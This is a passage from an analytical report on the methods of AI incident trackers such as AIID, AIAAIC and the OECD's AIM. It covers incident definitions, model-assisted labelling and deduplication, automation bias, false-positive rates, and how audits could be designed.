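Technical details are the most obvious gap. News articles rarely explain which version of a model a company used or how it had set up the system. Laws that require companies to report incidents would help, but Paeth and colleagues don't expect them to close the gap. A developer may not know how a customer modified its model, and the customer may have kept poor logs or lost them, so the information may no longer exist.

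The extent of the harm can be just as uncertain. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the scandal brought down the government. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm to each family has no clear end date. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. AIID has a single entry, Incident 101. This is convenient for readers, but it gives the scandal the same weight in incident counts as one robotaxi crash.

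Some harms may not have an identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately showed content about election fraud to users who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues see a danger to society but acknowledge that it is unclear whether any of these users were directly harmed. They say AIID chooses to include such cases. Version 2 of the guide is stricter and treats a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, so an editor might classify the YouTube report differently today.

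Severity is hard to judge for a related reason. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed one of the two sets of labels. Its labels separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Annotators struggled to tell whether intangible harm had occurred or only could have. Better definitions and examples reduced their disagreements but did not eliminate them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds. Agarwal and Nene also found severity hard to determine from the information in AIID and AIAAIC.

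CSET's definition of AI harm requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database's page about CSET's labels, not every incident in the database meets this definition. An analyst who needs a stricter definition can therefore leave out the incidents that don't meet it, but only if someone has labelled them.

The other set of labels, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, covers what an AI system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and it deals with uncertainty more directly. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", save the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. If a company later publishes a technical investigation, another expert can change a "potential" cause to a "known" one. Automated trackers could copy this method, which would be more useful than presenting a label as certain on the basis of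 three news articles.

It takes a lot of work, however. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, 188 incidents had these labels and 214 had CSET's, each only about a quarter of the database. They also admitted that AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty. Version 2 includes a template for a note attributing the claim of AI involvement to a particular source, but editors don't have to use it.

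### AIAAIC's wider scope

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) report in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that AIAAIC's repository contained more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, based on an estimated 10,000 or more news articles, research papers, legal documents and other reports. Agarwal and Nene counted only 905 incidents that May, so issues probably made up a large part of the repository.

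The entries that Agarwal and Nene examined include Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images and OpenAI scraping YouTube to train GPT-4. Whether these are incidents depends on the definition. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors that collecting data for AI training does not by itself make an event an AI incident, because no AI system has yet done anything. But AIID has an entry about publishers who allege that Anthropic deprived songwriters of revenue and control over their lyrics. Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics is fair use. The entry may belong for other reasons, for instance if Claude also reproduced the lyrics, but it shows that the two databases differ less in practice than in their rules.

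In another AIAAIC entry, ChatGPT "goes crazy" and produces gibberish. Without evidence that this hurt someone, AIID would probably treat it as a malfunction. AIAAIC's broader approach suits journalists and campaigners who want to follow public disputes about AI, but it is less useful for counting harms.

AIAAIC has also involved more people in deciding what its categories should mean. Abercrombie and colleagues, who include Charlie Pownall of AIAAIC, describe a working group of more than 25 volunteers who answered an open call in June 2023. The group met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus, which does not require everyone to agree. Members tested the draft categories by labelling entries from the repository and comparing their answers, and they revised the definitions when they disagreed. The result was nine main types of harm with 69 subcategories.

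This process makes disagreements useful because each one can reveal an unclear definition. However, it covers only the categories, not the decision to accept or reject a submission. In May 2024, outsiders could also see less of AIAAIC's data than of AIID's, because AIAAIC did not publish details of its contributors and showed its data on harms only to premium members. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of patterns of responsibility following AI harms, used only AIID, whose data were better structured for analysis.

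### Allegations and editors' biases

A small organisation that records allegations without judging them can list a lawsuit long before a court rules on it, but an unproven claim then adds as much to the total as an official finding. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to read the attached reports and separate allegations from admissions and findings. This is practical for 20 incidents about legal errors, but not for a chart of the whole database.

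Some allegations turn out to be wrong. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors should revise the entry and may have to remove it. They can only do this if they hear about the new evidence, and a correction usually gets less attention than the original story.

Atherton and McGregor also list biases that affect editors. An editor who already distrusts a company may accept a weak allegation against it, so the guide suggests asking what evidence would change the classification. Editors may apply their own country's ideas about privacy or free speech to an event elsewhere, and local reporting can help correct this. After a recall or a verdict, they may write as though the danger had been obvious from the start. They may also trust text or suggestions from software without checking them against the source.

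Agarwal and Nene raised similar concerns about both AIID and AIAAIC, including that reviewers' political leanings may influence their decisions. They recommended regular audits to look for misclassified entries and for incidents that don't meet the database's criteria. Version 2 of the guide sets audit priorities, but these mostly concern inconsistent names, duplicate labels, weak dates and overconfident titles. A more revealing audit would give two editors the same 100 submissions and compare which ones they accepted. The guide makes such a test possible by giving both editors the same written rules, but it doesn't report one.

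## The case for machine proposals with human decisions

Editors can control what enters a database without reading all the news. In the invented example of 1,000 news events a day, the software accepted 28, which an editor could check in under an hour. A careful editor would approve the 8 real incidents and reject the other 20, which would raise precision from 29% to 100%.

The editor would still not see the two incidents that the software rejected, so recall would stay at 80%. But a tracker with human approval can use more lenient software. If the software accepted 100 events a day and caught nine of the ten incidents, the editor would need about three hours and 20 minutes to pick them out. Without an editor, the same setting would add 91 false positives a day.

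This is the main argument for a mixed system, in which software proposes and people make some or all of the decisions. It works best if people spend their time where mistakes are costly. A wrong country label is easy to correct. A record that wrongly blames a company for a death is more serious, and if software merges two separate deaths into one record, nobody may notice. There are four common ways to divide the work:

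- Software finds or prepares material, and a person approves each item.
- People choose the incidents, and software labels them.
- Software accepts and labels records by itself, and people check a sample.
- Several models judge each record, and people review only the records on which the models disagree.

### Human approval of each proposal

AIID's editors already use software this way for parts of their work. A function called Fetch Info retrieves an article's text for the submission form, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat the result as a draft and check it against the source.

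Another tool looks for duplicates in AIID's list of companies, people and systems. It shows editors pairs of names whose similarity score is above a threshold they can adjust. A high score may mean that two entries refer to the same company, but it can also come from a parent and its subsidiary, or from a company and its product. Editors have to open both pages and compare the incidents listed there, and they are not allowed to merge two entries because of the score alone. This rule makes sense because a merge rewrites every incident that mentions the deleted entry, and editors can't undo it through the ordinary interface.

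The guide also sets rules for editors who use AI in their research. They must:

- open the source behind any citation, quotation, date or web address that an AI tool supplies
- search the incident list, likely aliases and, if available, a recent copy of the database before deciding that an incident is new
- check that the source really describes the material as AI-generated, and doesn't merely suspect it or rely on an unreliable detector
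- separate what the source reports from what they infer themselves
- confirm that every developer, deployer, harmed party and system is in the correct field
- reread the final title and description against the baseline report

The rule about searching guards against duplicate entries. If an AI tool searches for "Sullivan & Cromwell" but the existing entry uses only the name of the court case, the tool finds nothing and the editor creates a second one.

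An editor who follows all these rules still has to read the source closely, so the software mostly saves searching and typing. Atherton and McGregor give no figures on how many errors the checks catch. They divided the work of writing the guide in the same way. Generative AI tools helped with research and drafting, and Atherton and McGregor reviewed the text.

### Machine labels on incidents that people chose

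Labelling incidents by hand is slow. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators independently classified each incident, others reviewed their labels, and a random selection got a further quality check. That helps explain why only about a quarter of the database's incidents had CSET labels when Paeth and colleagues counted them.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses incidents chosen by AIID's editors and automates the labelling. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which Mylius built as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. That version sent two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For the first, the model read all the reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms and assigned the risk labels. For the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only structured information about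 the harms, not the original reports.

Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong ratings. An angry opinion piece about a chatbot's rude reply, for example, might make a trivial harm look severe. But the model can't rate a harm in the second step if it missed that harm in the first.

The tool stored a short justification for every label and rated whether the reports contained enough information. In spot-checks, Mylius found that the tool's severity rating differed from a human evaluator's by one or two points for around 20% of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, in some cases because the reports were sparse or contradicted each other. Differences were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for those that can be counted, such as deaths. Since the two experts in the MIT study of June 2026 agreed only weakly on severity,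 some of the 20% is probably due to the difficulty of judging severity rather than the quality of the software.

In that study, the experts discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative then tested eight models on the same ten incidents. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the experts had agreed with each other.

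This standard is easier to meet than it appears. Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If discussion then always leads them to the right answer, a model that is correct 70% of the time will agree with their consensus more often than they agreed with each other, even though it is less accurate than either of them. A fairer test would measure how often the model and a third expert each agree with the same consensus.

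The models did worst on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight had a negative kappa, which means they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With its five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on every set of labels. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they were based on, so the result may not carry over to other incidents. They plan a larger study and want to set some incidents aside for future checks.

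They also ran each model three times on every incident. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did so 69% of the time. Inconsistent answers add random noise to every chart, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Mengesha and colleagues had encouraging results on a related task. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and several people to judge which incidents matched a question that a monitoring body might ask, such as one about injuries from autonomous vehicles. For the vehicle question, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person, compared with 0.56 between two people. For a question about chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. They ran the model only once and had at most six pairs of people to compare, so they describe the result as a sanity check.

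By November 2026, a pipeline from the company Arcola AI had labelled every incident in AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative said on its timeline that the pipeline agreed with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, and that an article would follow. On its front page, the initiative still acknowledged that nobody had completed a systematic validation study, and it advised users to treat trends as indicative and check them with further analysis.

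That advice matters for claims such as the tracker's finding that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. Random mistakes would mostly make such a trend harder to see. But if the model tends to label any deepfake as fraud, the trend could partly reflect the growing number of deepfakes. A single label is easier to check, because the incident and its original reports remain in AIID whatever label the software attaches.

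### Automatic acceptance with a sampled audit

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gave software much more control. They wanted to know whether companies had warned their investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occurred, and they needed one list of incidents without duplicates. They combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM records from early September 2026 in several steps:

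1. A program joined records that had the same AIID number or linked to the same article.
2. A language model screened the AIM events that no human-made record covered.
3. A program grouped records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart.
4. A language model divided each group into separate incidents.
5. A language model compared pairs of human-made records that might describe the same incident, and pairs that the grouping might have split by mistake.

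The model screened AIM events by labeling each one "keep" or "drop" based on a summary. It kept an event only if harm had already occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. Ordinary malware, spyware and IT failures did not count unless the summary described AI as part of how they worked. The model also had to supply a supporting passage and a reason for each label. This step did not apply to AIID and AIAAIC records because a person had already accepted them.

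The grouping step's similarity measure gave rare words more weight than common ones, so two records that mentioned "Zoox" scored higher than two that mentioned "car". The model then received the titles, dates and summaries in each group. If it was unsure, it had to keep records apart, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

Allmendinger and colleagues didn't let the model merge two human-made records from AIID or AIAAIC during the grouping step. An editor who created two entries may have read all the reports and decided that the events were separate, while the model had only short descriptions. But the two databases often cover the same event, so a complete ban on merging would have left many duplicates. The model therefore compared such records as a pair, and if it judged them to be the same incident, two more runs checked the pair without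 seeing the first answer. The records counted as the same incident only if at least two of the three runs judged them to be.

The extra runs make wrong merges much rarer and miss few additional duplicates. Suppose each run mistakes two different incidents for the same one 10% of the time. A wrong merge requires a mistake in the first run and in at least one of the other two, which happens in 1.9% of cases (0.1 × 0.19). If each run recognises 90% of true duplicates, the three-run check still finds 89.1% (0.9 × 0.99). The 10% and 90% rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the runs make independent mistakes. A misleading summary that causes a mistake in one run will probably cause it again in another run of the same model, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

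The result was 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 came only from AIM. AIM held about 17,600 incidents and hazards at the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled every incident. A person labelled 100 of them for comparison and agreed closely with the model. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled 10% of the incidents, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. Every label needed an exact quotation from the record or an attached article, and a label was void if the quotation wasn't in the source. Quotations help reviewers more than the justifications in Mylius's tool do, because a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong label, but a simple program can check whether a quotation exists. A person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the label.

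An audit of 100 records gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If an auditor finds five mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. In a collection of 9,001 incidents, that is between roughly 150 and 1,000 mistakes, and the auditor has corrected only five of them. The estimate may be good enough for a chart, but it doesn't help a company that one of the uncorrected records wrongly accuses.

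Auditors also need to sample what the software rejected. The comparison of 100 labelled incidents could not reveal events the screening had wrongly dropped. Finding such mistakes takes a large sample. In the invented example, the 972 rejected events include two real incidents, and an auditor who checks 100 of the rejected events has only about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of them.

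An audit is most useful before the software processes all the incidents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to judge which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. Two researchers checked its answers for a random sample of 100 incidents. Agreement was substantial by the usual standard but below their reference level, so they revised the model's instructions before using them on the full set. The OECD could publish a similar check whenever it changes the models behind AIM.

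### Human review of disputed cases

If models usually agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, people can review only the disagreements. This works very well if the models make independent mistakes. For example, if three models choose among 20 categories and each is correct 80% of the time, all three will be correct in 51% of cases, and they will almost never all choose the same wrong category.

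Shared mistakes change this considerably. Suppose 10% of reports mislead all three models into the same wrong answer. The models then agree on the right answer in 46% of all cases and on a wrong answer in 10%. Almost one in five unanimous labels is therefore wrong, and no reviewer checks them.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tried using disagreement between models as a signal on a large scale. They wanted to compare real incidents with the expert ranking of risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. Most of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC. Incidents were grouped as "agree"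 if all three models chose the same category, "split" if only two did, and "disagree" if all three differed.

Lambros and Wilson treat these groups as levels of confidence but don't report how accurate the labels in each group were, so their study doesn't show how safe it is to skip review when models agree. One of them reviewed 1,200 incidents from all three groups, and they published the reviewer's labels alongside the models' consensus, so other researchers could work out each group's accuracy.

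Precision varied widely by category. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions, which attackers often combine with prompt injection. It was only 13% for weaknesses in the numerical databases that some AI systems use to look up documents, so about seven of every eight labels in that category were wrong. An editor with limited time might do better to review every incident in the unreliable categories, including those on which the models agreed.

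The reviewer's final label differed from the models' consensus for 553 of the 1,200 incidents, or 46%. The rate across all incidents may be lower, because the reviewed ones may have included an unusually large share of difficult cases. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rate to ambiguous categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies, for example, could be labeled misinformation, use of AI as a weapon, or an attack through video. Because there was only one reviewer, they can't tell how often a second person would have chosen the models' label.

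Models can also share a blind spot. The classifier behind the ranking never marked an incident as out of scope, although about 38% of the reviewed incidents fitted none of the categories. Several models with this flaw could assign the same category to an incident that belonged in none. To catch such mistakes, reviewers need to check a random sample of the unanimous cases as well as the disputed ones.

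### Automation bias

The main objection to all these arrangements is that reviewers may come to approve whatever the software proposes. Atherton and McGregor call this automation bias, and their remedy is for editors to check every important field against the source.

Training in AI and the freedom to choose whether to consult a model may not prevent automation bias. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) describes a small randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, in which doctors had both when using a language model to help with diagnosis. They still showed substantial automation bias when the model gave wrong advice.

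Unlike the doctors, editors can often settle a question by checking the source. If the software gives the wrong filing date for a motion, the correct date is on the document. The trial is more worrying for judgements that no document can settle, such as whether a teenager would have died without a chatbot's replies.

In Lambros and Wilson's study, a reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' answers, and this label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time. After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer rejected the consensus in only 46% of cases. If the 75% applies to all 1,200 incidents, disagreements fell from about 900 to 553. Some of that change may be automation bias, but the votes may also have helped the reviewer notice details they had missed. The reviewer still overruled the models in 553 cases, so they were not simply approving the models' answers.

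Even a reviewer with a strong bias can improve a tracker. If the reviewer in the invented example wrongly approved half of the 20 false positives, the tracker would gain 8 real incidents and 10 false ones, and its precision would be 44% instead of 29%. The harm comes from calling the result "human-reviewed", because people will assume it is much more reliable than that.

More accurate software could make reviewers less attentive. A reviewer who rejects most proposals has a constant reason to pay attention. If 98% of proposals are correct, the reviewer may approve dozens in a row before a false one appears, and by then may no longer be reading closely.

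Automation bias can also distort studies of a model's accuracy. In the workplace study, the two researchers marked whether they agreed with the model's answers, so they saw those answers before forming their own view. This probably inflated the agreement. Mengesha and colleagues found perfect agreement between the model and one person on the chatbot question, but they did not rely on the result because they suspected that the model's labels had leaked to that person during the rating.

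A tracker can measure the bias by having editors judge a random sample of proposals before they see the software's answer, as Lambros and Wilson's reviewer did. A second editor, who never sees the answer, then judges the same sample. If the first editor's changes after seeing the answer usually bring the two editors closer together, the software is probably helping. If the changes move them further apart, the first editor is probably deferring to the software.

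## How many entries are false positives

A tracker's false-positive rate is the share of its records that do not meet its own definition. The OECD does not appear to have published this rate for AIM's current software, and the editors of AIID and AIAAIC do not appear to have published theirs. The best evidence is a test of RiskNet's software, which suggests that a quarter to a half of the entries in an automated news feed could easily be false positives.

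### Four kinds of mistake

On 2 December 2026, the 20 newest records on the OECD's *AIM* page were 12 incidents and 8 hazards. They include examples of the four most common kinds of false positive.

Some records describe events that caused no harm. AIM lists as an incident a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in the UK. According to the record's machine-written explanation, the test shows "realized harm from AI use". The record also mentions attacks on Canadian government services, which do qualify as incidents, but AIM has a separate record for them.

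In other entries, AI was incidental. South Korea's Ministry of Justice put parole hearing records online with the personal details masked. People could remove the masking with AI tools or simply by copying and pasting the text, and the data of 507 people stayed exposed for over a year. AIID's but-for test would probably exclude this case, because the faulty masking would have exposed the same people without AI. The OECD's "directly or indirectly" wording is looser. Still, AIM's explanation for the label leaves out the copying and pasting and mentions only the AI.

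A source may also wrongly allege that AI did something. In late November, a rumour spread that an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Elon Musk amplified it, but experts and agencies found no evidence of a breach. AIM recorded the rumour as a hazard because it pointed to a "credible risk". An unconfirmed rumour is poor evidence of that risk, although the risk may well be real, since AIM's records for the next day include a British regulator's warning to banks about AI and cryptography.

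AIID accepts alleged harm, so an entry based on a false allegation can still meet its definition of an incident. This keeps AIID's false-positive rate low under that definition.

Finally, the article may describe a trend. One AIM incident is about AI data centres in the United States displacing farmland, polluting water and raising farmers' energy costs. The summary does not identify a data centre, farm or date. AIID's editors would reject this as a trend, and RiskNet's software would probably classify it as discussion. The OECD's definition is harder to apply, because it includes a "circumstance or series of events". A generous reader could accept the record under that definition, but then ten articles about the same trend could add ten incidents even if no new harm had occurred. A record about UN reports on the trafficking of girls has the same problem. The crimes are real and severe, but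 they took place over several years, and AIM gives the record a single date, 30 November 2026.

The simulated network and the parole records are doubtful, which is 2 of the 12 incidents, or 17%. Adding the two trend pieces raises the share to 33%. Twelve records from two days are far too few for an estimate. If all four are false positives, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

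The eight hazards look weaker. Most are warnings or announcements, including a stress test by the credit rating agency Fitch and new Chinese export controls on robots, which are meant to prevent harm. Another is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch a data centre into orbit. AIM lists risks including space debris and the difficulty of using hardware in space as collateral.

AIM's older software made similar mistakes. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024) is a Slovene paper by researchers who helped to develop AIM. It gives Apple's work on an "AI personality" to replace Siri as an example of an incident that the system detected, but this was a product plan. The researchers' search for incidents connected to Slovenia returned two results, one of which was about Microsoft's carbon emissions. AIM had linked it to Slovenia because an article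 remarked that the company used more electricity than the whole country.

### Correct records that mislead

A correctly labelled record can still become a false positive if someone counts a possible future harm as one that has already happened. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that AIM marked 25% of its records as future threats in August 2024. The share was 35% among American records that listed workers as affected, and 70% in arts and entertainment. By spring 2026, hazards made up 37% of AIM's records. Anyone who quotes AIM's total of about 19,533 as the number of times AI has caused harm is probably wrong about several thousand records, even if AIM labelled them all correctly.

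Keyword searches cause the same problem in AIID. Ledford searched its reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace", to find incidents in which AI affected workers. Only 57 of the 127 matching incidents were relevant, so counting every match would have more than doubled the number of labour incidents. All six matches for "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 for "compensation" were, partly because the word also appears in stories about settlements with consumers.

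### RiskNet's test on 2,000 articles

Zhang and colleagues tested how well RiskNet's software picks out specific events. They randomly sampled 2,000 reports from a large collection of AI news. Two people independently labelled each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They classified 1,400 reports as irrelevant, 407 as general discussion of AI risks and 193 as descriptions of a specific event.

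The software's precision for events was 0.90 and its recall was 0.76. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Event | Not an event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepts | 147 | 16 | 163 |
| Software rejects | 46 | 1,791 | 1,837 |
| Total | 193 | 1,807 | 2,000 |

The software wrongly flagged only 16 of the 1,807 reports that did not describe an event, a false positive rate of 0.9%, but it missed almost a quarter of the real events. Most of the missed events are recoverable, because RiskNet keeps the reports it labels as discussion, and the published figures for the other two categories imply that at least 34 of the 46 missed events were given that label. Someone who wanted higher recall could search the discussion reports again instead of starting from all AI news.

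This is a good test by the standards of the field, because the sample was random and included many irrelevant reports. Its main limitation is that nearly 10% of the sample described events, and the same software will have lower precision where events are rarer.

### The effect of a lower base rate

Precision depends on the recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

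Here are the results for 10,000 items if RiskNet's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same:

| Base rate | Real events accepted | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.65% (the test) | 735 | 80 | 90% |
| 3% | 229 | 86 | 73% |
| 1% | 76 | 88 | 46% |

As the base rate falls, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of real events falls sharply. At a base rate of 1%, more than half of the accepted items are wrong, even though the software's error rates are the same as in the test.

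These percentages are uncertain because they are based on only 16 false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.4%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would then be between 35% and 60%.

The same calculation applies to RiskNet. Its software accepted 8% of the reports in the test, but when the team ran it on 2.3 million AI-related English articles from Common Crawl, it accepted 80,200, or 3.5%, so events were probably rarer there. If the error rates were the same as in the test, about 20,000 of the accepted reports were false alarms, and precision was about 75% instead of 90%. The share of false alarms could be higher among RiskNet's incidents than among its reports, because a false alarm will often match no other report and so count as an incident by itself. Almost 30% of the incidents rest on a single report.

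The base rates of 1% and 3% match the two daily yields the OECD gives for AIM. But the table is an illustration, not a measurement of AIM. AIM classifies events instead of single articles, accepts hazards as well as incidents, and uses different models and a vote among articles.

The two yields also include AIM's mistakes, so they aren't true base rates. If AIM had RiskNet's error rates and accepted 10 events in 1,000, nearly nine of the ten would be false alarms. The December records appear to contain a much smaller share of false alarms. Either AIM's software raises fewer false alarms than RiskNet's, or the yield of 30 is more accurate.

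A low base rate can also distort trends. Suppose 10 real incidents occur among 1,000 AI news events a day. With RiskNet's error rates, the software accepts about 8 real incidents and 9 false ones. If a year later there are 2,000 AI news events a day but still only 10 real incidents, the software accepts about 8 real ones and 18 false ones. The tracker's daily count rises by more than half, though the number of real incidents hasn't changed.

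This weakens the argument that a consistent method produces reliable trends, because the share of wrong records can grow even if the software's error rates stay constant. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a January talk about AIM, incidents were a stable share of AI-related events. By September, the OECD described the share as falling on its website. If that decline is real, AIM's precision has probably fallen too, unless the OECD has improved the software.

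Political scientists met the same problem with GDELT and ICEWS, two large datasets in which software turns news reports into coded events such as protests. Wang and colleagues (2016, *Science*) found that the two datasets often disagreed about protests and that many records did not describe a real protest. The software of the time relied heavily on lists of words and phrases, so it could easily mistake an article about a past protest for a report of a new one. Today's language models are much better at telling the two apart, but a low base rate still reduces their precision.

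### Clues about AIM's precision

The only published precision figure for AIM is 89%, for its older classifier. About 75 of every 100 examples in that test were real incidents. With a recall of 90%, the classifier accepted about 67 of them. With a precision of 89%, it also accepted about 8 of the 25 examples that were not incidents, or about a third.

If the classifier had made mistakes at that rate on ordinary AI news, with a base rate of 3%, fewer than one in ten of its records would have been correct. It probably did much better in practice, because test examples are often harder than the average news story. But the 89% can't be used to estimate AIM's precision, even for the older records.

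AIM's size also suggests that it contained false positives. Grobelnik and colleagues counted 12,883 incidents and hazards in AIM at the end of August 2024. If it then added about 330 records a month, the Anti-Corruption Report's average for 2025, it should have held about 19,500 by spring 2026, but it held 14,530. The OECD seems to have removed or merged around 5,000 older records when it relabelled them, almost 40% of the August 2024 total. Some were probably duplicates, but it would be surprising if most of the older records had been sound.

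Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset seems to show an even larger drop. AIM held about 17,600 records at the time, and only 6,129 incidents that came from AIM alone remained after screening and merging. Not all of the difference is error, because AIM also records hazards. If 37% of the records were hazards, as in the spring, that accounts for about 6,500 of them. The other 11,100 or so were labelled as incidents, about 5,000 more than the 6,129 that remained.

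Many of those 5,000 records covered events that were also in AIID or AIAAIC, and others duplicated another AIM record. The share that the screening rejected as false was therefore probably well below 45%. Even a precise count of rejected records would only show how often one language model disagreed with another.

The released data may help estimate how many entries the screening kept but should have dropped. After the screening, a model read the full sources for each incident and could mark that they showed no harm to any person, organisation or other living thing. Counting those labels would give a rough minimum for the remaining false positives. The count would miss cases in which the harm was real but AI had little to do with it.

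Grobelnik and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AIM could verify incidents by comparing independent sources, using software that detects fake news, and checking records by hand. The current methodology includes none of these steps, and it takes a vote among articles without checking whether the articles are independent.

### Mistakes by human editors

Human editors also accept records that don't belong, but it is harder to say how often. The AI Incident Database has a public page of reports flagged for possible issues, but a flag means only that someone had a doubt, possibly about something minor. Corrections are also a poor measure of error, because a database that nobody checks will have very few.

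Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find AIID incidents from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Of the 12 matches, six were about individual people, three were safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give dangerous answers, and three were composite narratives, such as one based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

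Nobody was hurt in the safety tests, though they may be valuable evidence. In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor now say that a wrong answer that no one relies on is usually an issue or a product error. By that standard, three of the 12 incidents should probably be classed as issues. Twelve incidents on one subject can't represent the whole database, and the editors may have accepted the tests under an earlier version of the guide.

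A few such entries can dominate an analysis. Mengesha and colleagues also had the model estimate how many cases of harm each entry described. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Entries about individual cases account for only a handful of these, so nearly all of the increase probably comes from the composite narratives. Anyone counting cases has to check those entries first.

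Another human-made record in Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset concerns a Stanford study in which researchers ran recorded interviews through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. This is strong evidence of unequal performance, which has very likely harmed people who depend on such systems. But the study does not describe an event in which that happened, so an editor following AIID's current guide would probably list it as an issue.

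RiskNet is the closest thing to a large-scale outside check. Its software judged that 10% of AIID's reports and 9% of AIAAIC's did not describe an AI risk. In a separate test, the software wrongly rejected about 3% of relevant reports, so its mistakes probably explain only a third of these rejections. Some of the other rejected reports may be follow-up articles that barely mention AI. These figures are consistent with an error rate of perhaps a few per cent in both databases, but the software judged individual reports, so the result doesn't show that any incident is false.

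Human-curated records probably include a smaller share of false positives than AIM's. Submissions are much more likely than raw news articles to describe real AI incidents, so the editors would have an advantage even if they judged each article no better than software does.

### An audit that would settle the question

An audit of AIM would need random samples of both accepted and rejected events. Reviewers should see the two samples in mixed order, without the software's labels or explanations.

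The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a suitable procedure in its small study of labels. Two reviewers read the original reports separately, following the same instructions as the software and using no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer. An audit should publish both the initial and the agreed answers, because a claim that the software is 95% precise means very little if, for instance, the reviewers disagree about 15% of records.

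AIM analyses about 30,000 events a month. If 1% of them were real incidents and AIM had RiskNet's error rates, it would accept 229 real incidents and 263 false ones. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check all 492 in about 16 hours and would not need to sample them.

The rejected events would be difficult to audit. There would be about 29,500 of them, including 71 real incidents. Checking a random sample of 2,000 would take each reviewer 67 hours and find only about five of these incidents. From those five, the auditors would estimate recall at 76%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 57% and 91%.

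Reviewers could estimate recall more accurately by checking more of the events that the software almost accepted. In AIM, these include events that the smaller model passed and the larger one rejected, and events whose articles received different labels. If most of the 71 missed incidents were among 1,000 such events, finding them would take each reviewer about 33 hours. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the remaining events, because the software may have clearly rejected some real incidents. They would also have to weight the groups to correct for checking a larger share of the near misses, or they would underestimate recall.

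For every mistake, the reviewers should record whether there was no harm, AI was incidental, the claim about AI was false, or the article described a trend. The OECD could fix many of the mistakes involving trend articles by adding a discussion category like RiskNet's, but avoiding false claims about AI requires better sources. The reviewers should report results for incidents and hazards separately, because a good score for one could hide a bad score for the other.

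AIID could run the same audit on its accepted incidents and rejected submissions, with reviewers who had not handled them before. If the reviewers judged each item under both AIID's and the OECD's definitions, the results would also show how many apparent mistakes are really disagreements about what counts as an incident.

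## Telling one event from several

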